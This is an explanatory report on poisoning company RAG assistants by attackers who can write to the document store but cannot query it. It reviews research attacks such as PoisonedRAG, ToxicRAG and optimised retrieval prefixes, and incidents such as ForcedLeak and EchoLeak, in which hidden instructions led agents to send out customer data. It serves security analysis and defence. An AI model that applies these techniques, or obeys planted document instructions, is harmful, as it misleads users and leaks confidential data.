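# Attackers who can write to a company's document store but cannot query its AI assistant

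## How a document-answering assistant works, and what a write-only attacker can do

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of building AI assistants that look things up before they answer. When a person asks a question, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes the answer from those passages. Many companies run a RAG assistant over their own policies, wiki pages, support tickets, calendars and mail, because a public model was not trained on that material and the material keeps changing. Everything the assistant can search is its document store, which research papers usually call the corpus or the knowledge base.

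An assistant that answers from documents will also answer from one written to mislead it. Much of the research on this problem assumes that the attacker can query the assistant, or at least knows in advance what its users will ask. This report considers a weaker attacker, who can add text to the store but cannot query the assistant or see its replies. People who work on the problem disagree about how dangerous such an attacker is. Some think write access is nearly all an attacker needs. Others point out that the search fails to retrieve most planted documents. Still others are less concerned with the planted text than with what the assistant can read and send.

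### One question, from store to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document that enters the store into chunks, pieces that the system indexes and retrieves separately. According to *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), engineers usually cap the number of words or tokens (word fragments) in a chunk, and choose the cap by trying several values on a small set of test questions. A long travel policy might become thirty chunks, and a boundary can fall anywhere, including the middle of an argument.

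An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Some systems index word frequencies instead, as older search engines did, and some use both.

Suppose an employee now types "How do I submit my travel reimbursement?", an example from Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. The system turns the question into an embedding too, and the retriever, the component that ranks stored passages, compares it with the embedding of every chunk. The most common measure is cosine similarity. For a question embedding $u$ and a chunk embedding $v$,

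$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two lists as vectors, so only their direction affects the score, which always lies between −1 and 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), a chunk about expense claims at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96, and a chunk about parking at (1, 0) scores 0.6.

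The retriever keeps the $k$ chunks with the highest scores, the top $k$. Writing $E$ for the embedding model, $q$ for the question and $D$ for the set of stored chunks,

$$R_k(q,D)=\mathrm{Top}_k\,\{\,\mathrm{sim}(E(q),E(d)) : d\in D\,\}$$

$k$ is small, and Chang and colleagues use five in their experiments. In a company, the retriever should also leave out any document the user isn't allowed to open, which is called permission trimming.

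Under this formula, a planted chunk only has to outscore the weakest chunk that would otherwise have made the top $k$, so it need not closely resemble the question. Chang and colleagues write this as a threshold, which an attacker who cannot read the store does not know. The threshold is high if the company has ten good pages on travel reimbursement, but a mediocre match will exceed it if nobody documented the procedure.

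The last step before the model writes is assembly. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, give it as

$$p' = p_{sys}\oplus R_k(q,D)\oplus q$$

where $p_{sys}$ is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and $\oplus$ means joining pieces of text according to a template. The model receives $p'$ as one input. Headings and formatting may mark where the company's instructions stop and the retrieved chunks begin, but both arrive through the same channel, as text, and the model has to work out from the text what each part is for. Every attack discussed from here on depends on that.

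### What the attacker has and lacks

A write-only attacker can add one or a few documents to the store through a support ticket, an email or an edit to a shared page. They also know what is public, including how RAG assistants generally work, what the company does, which products it sells and what its published documents look like. They can test drafts on surrogate models, which are public embedding and language models that stand in for the target's unknown ones.

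Write-only attackers cannot send the assistant a question or see its answers to anyone else. They cannot see or change its system prompt or the weights of its models (the numbers set during training). They usually cannot read, alter or delete other people's documents either, though a contractor with a wiki account may well be able to read part of the wiki. That access helps the attacker by showing what the planted document will compete with.

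Formal classifications of attackers tend to leave out those who can only write to the document store. In *RAG Security and Privacy*, Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025) propose what they believe is the first formal threat model for RAG, with four types of adversary. The weakest knows nothing about the model's internals or the documents, but can still send queries and observe the outputs. A write-only attacker can't do that, but can put text into the store, which the ability to send queries does not by itself allow.

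The closest match in the research literature is the attacker in *MIRAGE*. Chen and colleagues assume that this attacker does not know the contents of the store, the retriever, the language model, the system prompt or the users' questions, and can insert only one document. The attacker starts from a legitimate public document and uses a language model to generate questions that different kinds of reader might ask about it. The attacker then revises a false version of the document against surrogate models and inserts it once. Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections (biomedical literature, financial reports and news events), asking the assistant a question that had not been used to write the planted document. This reproduces the attacker's lack of knowledge fairly well, except that the question always concerned the source document the attacker had started from. The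 experiment therefore measures how well the attack works when a user asks a relevant question, but not how often users ask one.

### The vocabulary of access

Papers describe attackers with a handful of stock terms, and the terms answer different questions. An attacker can fit several of them at once.

| Term | What it tells the reader | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The attacker sees the internals of a component, such as its weights | Whether they know the users' questions or can read the store |
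| Black-box | The attacker does not see the internals | Whether they can send queries, and whether they know the users' questions |
| Insert-only | The attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete existing ones | What they can do with the retriever and the language model |
| Query-blind | The attacker does not know what users will ask | Everything else |

The definition of insert-only comes from *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats access to the store, the retriever and the language model separately. This helps explain combinations that otherwise look odd. For example, *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) studies an attacker who has the retriever's weights but cannot read any document in the store. This can happen because many systems use a public embedding model that anyone may download; one model tested in the paper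 had more than 300 million downloads by early 2025. A write-only attacker who guesses the right model has an exact copy of the target's retriever, but doesn't know that the guess was right.

Query-blindness also comes in degrees. Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish an attacker who knows the exact questions, one who knows what kind of question to expect, and one who knows almost nothing. They regard the second case as the realistic one, and for a company it probably is. An outsider can guess that employees ask about expenses, leave and passwords without seeing the log of questions.

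The term "black-box" causes the most confusion because papers use it for different kinds of access. Tran and colleagues use it to mean that the attacker can interact with a component through its inputs and outputs, which for a language model means asking questions and reading replies. *InceptionRAG* (2026) uses the term the same way, and its attacker sends questions to a public interface and reads the final answers. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) allows the same access but limits the attacker to six queries to find out which sources and claims the assistant relies on, one inserted document, and one further query to see whether it worked. The black-box attacker of Chang and colleagues never queries the assistant but does query its embedding model, for as little as 21 US cents per target question. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), black-box knowledge includes the type of retriever, how the system prepares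 its documents, and the family of language model.

Other papers use "black-box" for an attacker much closer to write-only. In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which later papers commonly use as a comparison, the black-box attacker cannot read the store or query the retriever or the language model. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) further limits the attacker to a single insertion of at most 100 words. Yet both attackers choose the target question in advance, and in the experiments the assistant then receives that question. The same is true of *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), whose black-box attacker has write access and knows "only the target question", and of *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes its setting as black-box but "not as knowledge-free".

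Researchers grant so much under that name probably in part because the word has long referred, in machine-learning security, to a model's internals, which don't include a user's question. It is also convenient. To report a success rate, researchers need questions with known right answers and a chosen wrong answer for each. Public benchmarks supply the questions, and in the simplest experiment, researchers write one planted document per question and then ask exactly that question.

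Assuming that the attacker knows the exact question concedes a lot, though. Such an attacker can build the planted text around the question and be fairly confident of a high similarity score. Hu and colleagues found that slight rephrasing of the question could cut the effectiveness of existing attacks by half. The assumption is also common. Chen and colleagues compared the requirements of twelve earlier attack methods and found that eleven needed either the exact question or its topic. The twelfth needed the retriever's weights and the ability to see other documents in the store. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 64 papers on attacks and found that 33 fixed the target beforehand. The other 31 aimed at unknown questions or unknown records, but these include attacks that extract a store's contents by questioning the assistant repeatedly,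 which a write-only attacker cannot do.

So a success rate from a "black-box" paper may overstate what a write-only attacker can achieve. Readers can judge this by checking whether the attacker in the paper knew the question.

### What the attacker wants

The attacker's goal that papers measure most often is misinformation, in which the assistant repeats a false statement as fact. In the standard example, from Zou and colleagues, the assistant tells a user that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. A company has more to fear from a wrong account number for supplier payments, or a safety limit with one digit changed. The planted document need not contain anything that looks like an attack, because the attack works if the model uses its claim as evidence.

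In an instruction override, the attacker plants a document containing commands, hoping that the model will read them and carry them out instead of the user's request. This technique is called indirect prompt injection. It differs from planting false information, which requires no commands, so a filter that looks for commands in documents will not catch a false policy memo.

In an exfiltration attack, the attacker tries to move confidential data to a place where they can read it. Xu and colleagues count 16 papers on attacks whose main aim is to extract private content from the store. These attacks mostly work by questioning the assistant and studying its replies. A write-only attacker never sees the replies, so they need another way to get the data out, such as an email that the assistant sends or a web address that it contacts.

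These goals overlap, since an attacker can inject an instruction to state a falsehood or to send a file. They are still worth separating because a model may readily repeat a document's false claims but rarely follow its instructions. Similarly, if an assistant cannot contact the outside world, stealing data through it may be nearly impossible even when it is easy to make it give false answers.

Some papers study a fourth goal, stopping the assistant from answering at all. Xu and colleagues classify this as an availability problem and cite attacks, including Blocker and MutedRAG, in which planted text makes the model refuse legitimate questions. Benchmarks seldom treat it as a separate goal, and Zhurekbay and colleagues explicitly exclude it. For most companies it would be a nuisance that users notice, whereas they may not notice a fluent wrong answer.

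### From a planted document to harm

Whatever the attacker's goal, the planted document must reach the top $k$ for a question that somebody asks, and must then change what the assistant says or does. Zou and colleagues named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and observed that they can conflict. A text that only repeats the question would score very high on similarity but contain nothing the model could use in an answer, while one written purely to persuade may stray from the words and topics that people search for. They therefore wrote the text in two parts, one for each condition, and most later methods make a similar compromise.

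The share of relevant questions for which the planted document reaches the top $k$ is its retrieval rate. The share of those cases in which the assistant then does what the attacker wanted is success given retrieval. Multiplying them gives end-to-end success:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{output changed}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

Results from Chen and colleagues show how far an attack's overall success rate can fall below the rate for either step. On the biomedical collection, when the attacker targeted one particular fact, the planted document reached the top five in 75.7% of trials, and the assistant adopted the false claim in 78.3% of those, for an overall rate of about 59%. When the attacker tried to falsify a whole document's worth of facts at once, the rates were 40.2% and 46.8%, for an overall rate of about 19%.

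The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In the single-fact experiment, raising $k$ from five to twenty increased the retrieval rate to 95.1%, because the assistant retrieved more chunks, but lowered the rate of success given retrieval to 62.8%, because more genuine chunks appeared alongside the false one. The overall success rate, which is the product of the two, stayed close to 60%, so either rate alone would mislead a reader about how a larger $k$ affects the attacker's chances.

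The second rate also has to come from cases in which the retriever actually returned the document. Chang and colleagues complain that many tests of indirect prompt injection skip retrieval. Some put the hostile text in the latest email and have the user ask about the latest email. Others build a store in which the hostile text is the only malicious item and is certain to appear in the model's input. Researchers can learn a good deal about obedience from such tests, but cannot use them to measure end-to-end success.

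For a company the number that matters is a count, and that needs one more factor, the number of relevant questions people ask:

$$\text{expected affected answers} = N\times r\times s$$

with $N$ for relevant questions in a given period, $r$ for the retrieval rate and $s$ for success given retrieval. Take an invented example. Employees ask 40 questions a month about supplier payments, a planted document reaches the top $k$ for 0.7 of them, and the assistant adopts its claim in 0.5 of those cases. The expected number of affected answers is 40 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 14 a month. Halve any one of the three and the total drops to seven.

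Benchmarks measure $r$ and $s$ but not $N$, which depends on the company and which a write-only attacker can only guess. A document about an obscure procedure may come up in every search about that procedure and still do no harm, because nobody searches for it.

The estimate counts all affected answers equally, which suits misinformation better than exfiltration. If one success is enough to lose a password, the chance of at least one success is a better measure. In another invented example, a much weaker document has a retrieval rate of 0.05 and a success rate of 0.2 once retrieved, so it works on one relevant question in a hundred. Over 40 relevant questions, the expected count is only 0.4. If the questions were independent, the chance of at least one success would be $1-0.99^{40}$, or about 33%. The true chance is probably lower, because people ask similar things and the same document fails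 for the same reason each time, but a low average rate is still much less reassuring when the attacker needs to succeed only once.

### What blindness costs

An attacker who can query the assistant can ask the question they care about, see which sources the reply relies on, and write the planted text to fit. A write-only attacker has to write without that feedback. They do not know the chunk size, so the system may cut the planted passage in two and leave the persuasive half in a chunk that no longer resembles the question. Hu and colleagues argue that published attacks look stronger than they are because researchers often test them on collections of very short documents, which are never cut. A write-only attacker also does not know which other passages the planted one must compete with, so they cannot tell how closely it has to match the question.

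Attackers can make up for part of this by testing their documents on surrogate models. Lu and colleagues have a language model read each draft and answer the target question, then revise the draft if the model doesn't give the intended wrong answer. This tests the generation condition but not the retrieval condition. Chen and colleagues test both, and documents they tuned on one company's embedding model reached the top five in 75.1% of trials against a different one. No surrogate can reproduce the target's own document store, including any true documents that contradict the attacker's.

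The attacker in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* uses a final query to check whether the document worked. A write-only attacker learns of success only if something happens outside the system, such as a payment arriving or a request reaching a server they control. If nothing happens, the planted text may be in a chunk that never ranks high enough to be retrieved, the model may have ignored it, or nobody may have asked a relevant question. Each problem needs a different correction, and the attacker cannot tell which one occurred. They can plant more versions, but each additional document is another chance for somebody to notice.

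A write-only attacker also cannot choose the victim or the timing. The attack takes effect only when someone asks a relevant question. That person may be a trainee with access to nothing of interest, and the question may come months later or never. An attacker who wants the finance director's assistant to go wrong on the day of a large transfer cannot arrange this.

But the same arrangement also has advantages for the attacker. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that one planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and that a defence that inspects only what users type will not detect it. The attacker does not need to be active when the document takes effect.

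## The view that write access is nearly enough

People who think write access is nearly all an attacker needs argue that outsiders can easily put text into a company's document store, and that a handful of planted documents can then change the assistant's answers. *The Attack Vector You Ship With Every Open RAG System* (tianpan.co, 2026), written by a practitioner, combines these points to argue that a company whose assistant searches helpdesk tickets, wiki edits, customer feedback or shared notes has already given attackers a way in. Mohanty and colleagues similarly argue that because a retriever returns whatever looks close to the question, true or false, anyone who can write even a few documents controls part of what the model reads, and therefore part of what it tells people.

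### Ways into the store

Email is the most open route. Anyone who knows an employee's address can put text in that employee's mailbox, and many workplace assistants search mail. An attacker only had to send the victim an email to exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Cato Networks (2025) reported that the email could come from any address. Strangers can also put text in an employee's account by sending a calendar invitation. The Hacker News lists invitations, emails and shared Google Docs as ways to exploit GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise. Sending an email or invitation doesn't give the sender access to the assistant, so an outsider who relies on either is strictly a write-only attacker.

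Email gives the attacker limited reach. A message normally sits in one person's mailbox, and permission trimming should keep it out of everyone else's results, so the assistant can retrieve it only when answering the recipient's questions. The attacker could email 500 employees, but any one of them might read the message and report it.

An outsider can share a document with one employee, who may move it to a team folder where the assistant can retrieve it to answer questions from a whole department. The outsider still cannot query the assistant. Neither can a supplier who leaves an invoice, or an applicant who leaves a CV, in an upload-only folder. These uploaders also cannot see what else the folder contains or tell whether the assistant searches it.

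Support tickets are less clear-cut. A customer writes the ticket, and the support staff's assistant, which the customer cannot query, may later search it for similar problems. But many companies also offer customers a chatbot, which may search some of the same material. According to Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can take in text from web chat, Teams, mailboxes and SharePoint forms, and the default settings do not require web-chat users to log in. A customer who can submit text to an agent and also question it can test a planted document and revise it, which makes them stronger than a write-only attacker.

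Accounts inside the company often include query access. Zou and colleagues mention insiders as a source of planted text in private stores, and Zhurekbay and colleagues add third parties who contribute to a company's knowledge base. A contractor with a wiki login may or may not have a licence for the assistant. Someone who steals a regular employee's password probably gets access to the assistant too, and can ask it for anything that employee is allowed to see. They might still plant a document to deceive colleagues with more access. A stolen supplier account, by contrast, gives the attacker a familiar sender's name but no access to the assistant.

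Some stores also take in public web pages. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that attackers could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Those attackers can query the assistant only if it is public, and an internal company assistant usually isn't.

### ForcedLeak: a web form that feeds a sales database

Many companies have a web form where visitors can ask for a quote or a call back. Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records, has a feature, Web-to-Lead, that turns each submission into a record of a possible customer, or lead. These visitors are outsiders, such as the conference attendees mentioned in SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. They don't need an account, and filling in the form doesn't let them query the company's assistant.

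In July 2025 the security company Noma Security reported a flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Agentforce would follow instructions that a stranger had typed into the form's description field. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) describes the attack. The attacker submits the form, and an employee later asks Agentforce, in ordinary words, to process the incoming leads. Along with the employee's request, the agent carries out the hidden instructions, looking up sensitive lead information in the sales database and sending it out as part of a request for an image. The image request goes to a web domain that Salesforce still trusted although its registration had expired, and that anyone could have bought for about $5. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws.

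This is close to the best case for the view. The attacker had no account and asked no questions. They also had little need to worry about retrieval, because the employee wanted the agent to go through new leads, including the attacker's submission. A ticket or a job application can work in the same way, since it is somebody's job to deal with each one. For these routes, Chang and colleagues' complaint about tests that skip retrieval carries less weight, because employees do ask about the item that contains the attack.

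Salesforce took back the expired domain and stopped its agents from sending output to web addresses outside a trusted list. The form stayed open because it exists to collect text from strangers. In April 2026, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* covered another attack through a public lead form, in which researchers got Agentforce to send lead data by email. It also covered a Microsoft Copilot flaw that let text in a SharePoint form trigger connected actions and send customer data to an attacker's email address. Both companies have patched these flaws.

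It is less clear whether anyone used the April flaws against a real company. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) classifies them as an incident in which data leaked, while Security Boulevard describes them only as flaws that could have let outsiders leak data. Either way, the premise that writing is easy looks sound, because even a company that restricts who edits its wiki has to accept text from outsiders to do business.

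### Links that carry the attacker's question

Another group of attacks looks similar in the headlines but works differently, because the attacker writes the question that the assistant runs. In 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed three flaws of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot assistants, which it named Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. Varonis' *CoSnitch* explains that all three need only one click on a link that looks legitimate. A web address can carry a question for Copilot, much as it can carry a search term. The attacker sends the victim a link to Microsoft's own site that contains the question. When the victim clicks, Copilot runs the question with the victim's access.

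SearchLeak affected the enterprise version of Copilot. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the link could make Copilot search the victim's mailbox for something specific, such as a security code, and could reach any indexed file the victim had permission to open. Reprompt affected the consumer version, and The Hacker News says it did not affect customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reprompt's first question told Copilot to fetch further instructions from the attacker's server, which could then adapt each instruction to Copilot's previous reply, but an attacker with only write access has no such exchange with the assistant.

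CoSnitch also concerned the consumer product, as United Nations University points out. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the researchers discovered it by asking Copilot, over a long conversation, why it refused certain requests. A write-only attacker couldn't have questioned a company's internal assistant this way. One part of CoSnitch does resemble a planted document. A malicious web page could put the attacker's instructions into Copilot's permanent memory for a user, but only if the user asked Copilot to summarise that particular page.

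All three attacks fall outside the threat model because their links send the assistant a question, which a write-only attacker cannot do. An attacker using such a link does not have to guess what the victim will ask or compete for a place in the top $k$. Of Reprompt, SearchLeak and EchoLeak, only EchoLeak is evidence for the view, because it shows that an outsider's text can reach the model when an employee asks an ordinary question. The Next Web groups the three as a single pattern, which is reasonable for someone studying which instructions Copilot will follow.

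### Five documents for one question

The second premise, that a few documents suffice, goes back to *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou and colleagues posted in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Their attacker chooses a question and a false answer to it. In the black-box version, the attacker includes the question itself in the planted text to satisfy the retrieval condition, since no other text would resemble the question more closely. To satisfy the generation condition, the attacker adds a passage of about 30 words, written by a language model, that supports the false answer. If a model that reads only this passage does not give the false answer, the attacker generates another. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

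Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public sets of questions. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO draws on web pages. They sampled 100 questions from each set, planted five texts for each question, and had the retriever return five passages. With Google's PaLM 2 model, the assistant gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. The lowest rate across all eight models tested was 88%. They counted a success if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, which can overcount slightly. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, this method gave a rate of 97%, while people who read the replies found 92%.

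Both parts of the planted text, the question and the false passage, affect whether the attack succeeds. When Zou and colleagues planted only the question on Natural Questions, the retriever returned it every time, but the assistant gave the false answer in 3% of cases. When they planted only the false passages, it gave the false answer in 69% of cases, because the retriever returned only about half of them.

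A larger store gave little protection. Zou and colleagues repeated the test on a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages and measured success rates between 94% and 100%. A planted text competes only with the passages closest to the question, so millions of passages about other subjects don't affect the result. Access to the retriever's weights did not help the attacker much. With PaLM 2, success on Natural Questions was 97% with or without the weights, and success on HotpotQA was 94% with them and 99% without. An attacker who knows the question seems to need very little other information.

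The tianpan.co article opens with the best-known version of this result, in which five documents in a store of 2.6 million give a 97% success rate. It leaves out that the attacker planted five texts for each of 100 questions, 500 in all, and that the retriever also returned five texts per question. On Natural Questions, 96% of the passages the model read were planted, leaving almost no genuine evidence.

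The attack succeeds less often when the model is given more text. On HotpotQA, success fell to 41% when the retriever returned 50 passages instead of five, which is still high for five false passages among 50. Against an agent that could search several times before answering, the success rates on the three question sets were 72%, 58% and 52%. Mohanty and colleagues reran the attack on the full Natural Questions store with Zou and colleagues' planted texts but a different retriever and different language models, and measured a 79% success rate.

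### One document for one question

Somebody might notice five pages that all make the same odd claim, so later researchers tried to succeed with a single page. ToxicRAG, which Lu and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a planted document that reads like a correction notice. It gives the previously accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to several authorities. In the paper's example, about who played a part in a film, the document says that earlier cast lists named one actor but newly catalogued studio contracts give the role to another. The attacker has no access to the target's models and does not know which embedding model it uses.

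Lu and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of the same three sets on four small open models. They also tested *PoisonedRAG* with only one planted text per question, and its success rate fell to between 22% and 46%. ToxicRAG did much better, so how the attacker presents the false claim evidently matters a lot when there is only one document.

| Question set | Genuine texts in the store, PoisonedRAG | Success with five planted texts per question | Genuine texts in the store, ToxicRAG | Success with one planted text per question |
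|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 88–97% | 115–127 | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 93–99% | 200 | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89–96% | 9,139 | 61–63% |

The stores in the ToxicRAG experiments were tiny. For each question set, Lu and colleagues kept only the genuine passages that the benchmark links to the 100 sampled questions, then added 100 planted documents, so planted documents made up nearly half of the Natural Questions store. The attacker wrote only one document for each question, but the retriever returned more than two planted documents per question on average. The extra ones, written for other questions, took places that genuine passages might have filled in a real store.

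The MS-MARCO result is more informative, because only about 1% of that store was planted. The retriever returned at least one planted document for 66% of the questions, and the assistant gave the false answer to between 61% and 63%. The attack therefore succeeded more than 90% of the time when a planted document was retrieved, and most failures occurred because none was. Lu and colleagues also tried HotpotQA stores of up to 100,000 genuine documents. ToxicRAG's success rate changed less with store size than that of CorruptRAG, an earlier one-document attack, but even the largest store was a small fraction of the full collection.

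The reported success rates are also unstable. Lu and colleagues ran each test once, and two of their runs on Natural Questions with the same language model, retriever and settings gave success rates of 88% and 71%. CorruptRAG's success rate varies even more between papers. Mohanty and colleagues list its published rates as 86% to 98%, whereas Lu and colleagues measured 28% to 77% with their smaller models. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five one-document attacks on eight language models and found that none was the strongest everywhere. One document can clearly be enough, but a company can't use these papers to determine how often one would succeed in its own store.

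### Whether anyone asks the question

All these attackers know the target question. Even the attacker in Hu and colleagues' paper, who can neither query nor inspect the target system, starts from a fixed list of questions. A success rate of 97% therefore applies only when somebody asks the target question.

Planted texts of this kind have almost no effect on other questions. When Zou and colleagues tried 1,000 questions that their attacker had not targeted, the planted texts influenced retrieval for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. In the *Logic Hijacking of RAG* experiments, the retriever did not return the planted document for any of 100 unrelated questions. This helps the attacker stay hidden, because people who ask about other things see nothing wrong. But it also makes the attack depend heavily on how well the attacker has guessed what people will ask.

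Suppose employees ask 200 questions a month about leave, and the attack succeeds for 90% of the questions that the attacker prepared for. If the attacker's guesses cover 30% of the 200, about 54 answers a month will be wrong. If they cover 1%, about two will be. The published success rate would be 90% in both cases.

Supporters of the view reply that attackers can guess common workplace questions. This reply is stronger than it may seem, because an attacker who wants to spread a particular falsehood already knows what the relevant questions will be about. For example, an attacker who wants to change the account number for supplier payments only has to guess how people will phrase questions about those payments.

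The exact phrasing of a question may not matter much. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each target question in five ways and left the planted texts unchanged. Success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Hu and colleagues found that success halved. The drops were much smaller here perhaps because Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question, so the attack could work even if some of them weren't retrieved. Their reworded questions also kept the full meaning of the originals, whereas real employees leave out details, ask two things at once or use names of internal systems that outsiders don't know.

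An attacker who wants to steal data has more freedom. The victim's question doesn't matter as long as the assistant reads the planted instructions, so the attacker can target the subjects people ask about most. The software developer Simon Willison describes how the researchers who found EchoLeak did this with an email containing several passages, each written to match a likely subject such as onboarding new employees or managing leave. Chunking helps the attacker because one email can cover several subjects, provided each passage is short enough not to be split.

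With forms and tickets, as in ForcedLeak, the attacker hardly has to guess. The reply is weaker for a planted wiki page or shared file, which has to be retrieved by search. The questions an outsider can guess most easily, such as those about leave, expenses or passwords, are also the ones a company is most likely to have answered in its own documents. Those documents compete with the planted one for the top $k$ results, and an outsider has little chance of knowing which questions the company has never documented.

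## The view that most planted documents are never retrieved

A planted document has no effect unless the retriever ranks it alongside or above the company's own pages. Sceptics note that many published demonstrations leave out this step, and conclude that the high success rates mostly measure how models react to hostile text that a researcher has already given them. They argue that an attacker who can only write to the store will usually fail earlier, because the planted document is never retrieved.

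Chang and colleagues' 2026 USENIX Security paper contains both the best evidence for this view and the best reply to it. They show that retrievers do not return ordinary injected commands, then describe a way to get the same commands retrieved.

### Tests that leave out the search

Chang and colleagues point out another shortcut, in which the user's question must contain a string of words that the researchers tuned using the retriever's weights. An outsider cannot make employees type such a string.

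One earlier team tried to get its malicious emails retrieved in response to ordinary questions. The team had designed an email worm, a message that gets an assistant to forward copies of it, and began each email with a harmless description of a company so that more searches would return the email. When Chang and colleagues tested this method, the retrieval rate was effectively zero.

### Eleven collections and no retrievals

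Chang and colleagues tested how often a planted command would be retrieved without help, using 11 collections from BEIR, a standard set of benchmarks for search systems. The collections include web passages, biomedical papers, financial questions and sources for fact-checking, and the largest holds 8.8 million documents. The researchers sampled 100 questions from each collection. For each question, they added one document containing only a command to answer "Yes" whatever the user had asked, then checked whether the retriever returned it among its top five results. The retriever never did so on any of the 11 collections, regardless of the collection's size or the question's length.

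A command about how to answer has almost nothing in common with a question about pension contributions, so their embeddings point in different directions. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues measured similarities of around −0.1 between a question and injected text. Genuine documents score far higher. Even on NFCorpus, a medical collection where genuine documents offered weak competition, the fifth-best averaged about 0.64.

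Chang and colleagues call the score that a planted document has to beat the competition level. For a question $q$, it is the similarity score of the $k$-th best document in the store before the attacker adds anything:

$$c_k(q)=k\text{-th largest value of }\mathrm{sim}(E(q),E(d))\text{ over } d\in D$$

The level depends on how well the store covers the subject of the question, not on how many documents it holds.

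The competition level also helps to explain which attacks fail after the attacker has improved the planted text. On MS MARCO, the collection of web passages, the competition level averaged about 0.82 for the questions where Chang and colleagues' optimised attack failed and 0.75 for those where it succeeded. The attack never failed on NFCorpus.

These averages come from one embedding model. Other models spread their scores differently, so a company can't treat 0.82 as a safe level for its own store. Comparing questions within one store is more useful. A company could run a log of real questions through its retriever and record the fifth-best score for each. The subjects with the lowest recorded scores are those where a planted document needs the lowest score to be retrieved.

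### False documents on the right subject

The finding of zero retrievals applies to planted documents that contain only commands. An attacker who wants the assistant to repeat a falsehood has to write about the subject of the question anyway, so the document resembles the question without special effort. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the retriever returned about half of the false passages even when they did not include the question.

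An older study supports the same conclusion, although Chang and colleagues cite it for its low success rates. In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) built a RAG assistant using popular software with its default settings. They gave it 119 pages that each answered one question, plus 3,000 unrelated pages, and then added one page with a false answer for each question. Their attacker was closer to write-only than most, and knew roughly what users would ask but not the exact wording or how the system was configured.

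Without optimisation, the false page supplied about two of the six chunks that the model read, but the assistant gave only the false answer to 19% of the questions. It gave both answers to another 19% and only the correct one to 43%. De Stefano and colleagues then tried five ways of making the false page rank higher. The better methods succeeded on around 40% of questions, or up to 60% if replies containing both answers count as successes. Planting two unoptimised pages worked about as well as optimising one.

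The retriever did not limit these attacks. De Stefano and colleagues suggest that the language model mostly did, because changes to the rest of the system had little effect. Their models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4, are now old, so the 40% figure is mainly of historical interest. They also found that a false page on the right subject easily gets into the results. That finding depends less on the language model, but their store was small and held only one genuine page per question.

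The sceptics' claim that most planted documents are never retrieved is much stronger for an attacker who wants the assistant to obey a command than for one who wants it to repeat false information.

### A short prefix that gets commands retrieved

Chang and colleagues answer their own finding by splitting the planted document into two parts. One part is the command, $d$. The other is a short prefix, $x$, which serves only to make the whole document resemble a chosen question. The attacker looks for the prefix that maximises

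$$f(x)=\mathrm{sim}\big(E(q),\,E(x\oplus d)\big)$$

among all prefixes of a fixed length. Without knowing $c_k(q)$, the attacker pushes the score as high as possible and hopes that it is enough. Nothing in the objective requires the prefix to make sense to a human reader.

The search for a good prefix calls the embedding model up to 150,000 times to compare candidates, but does not use the model's weights. The search cost $0.21 per question with the OpenAI and Voyage AI models tested, and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's.

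A prefix of three tokens put the command in the top five for 28% of questions, averaged over the 11 collections. Five tokens raised this to 63% and ten tokens to 94%. Five of the collections reached 100%. The lowest figures with ten tokens were 74% on MS MARCO and 78% on ArguAna, a collection of arguments. Prefixes of about 15 tokens typically brought both above 80%. Copying the question in front of the command, as Zou and colleagues' attacker does, worked less well, reaching only about 20% on ArguAna.

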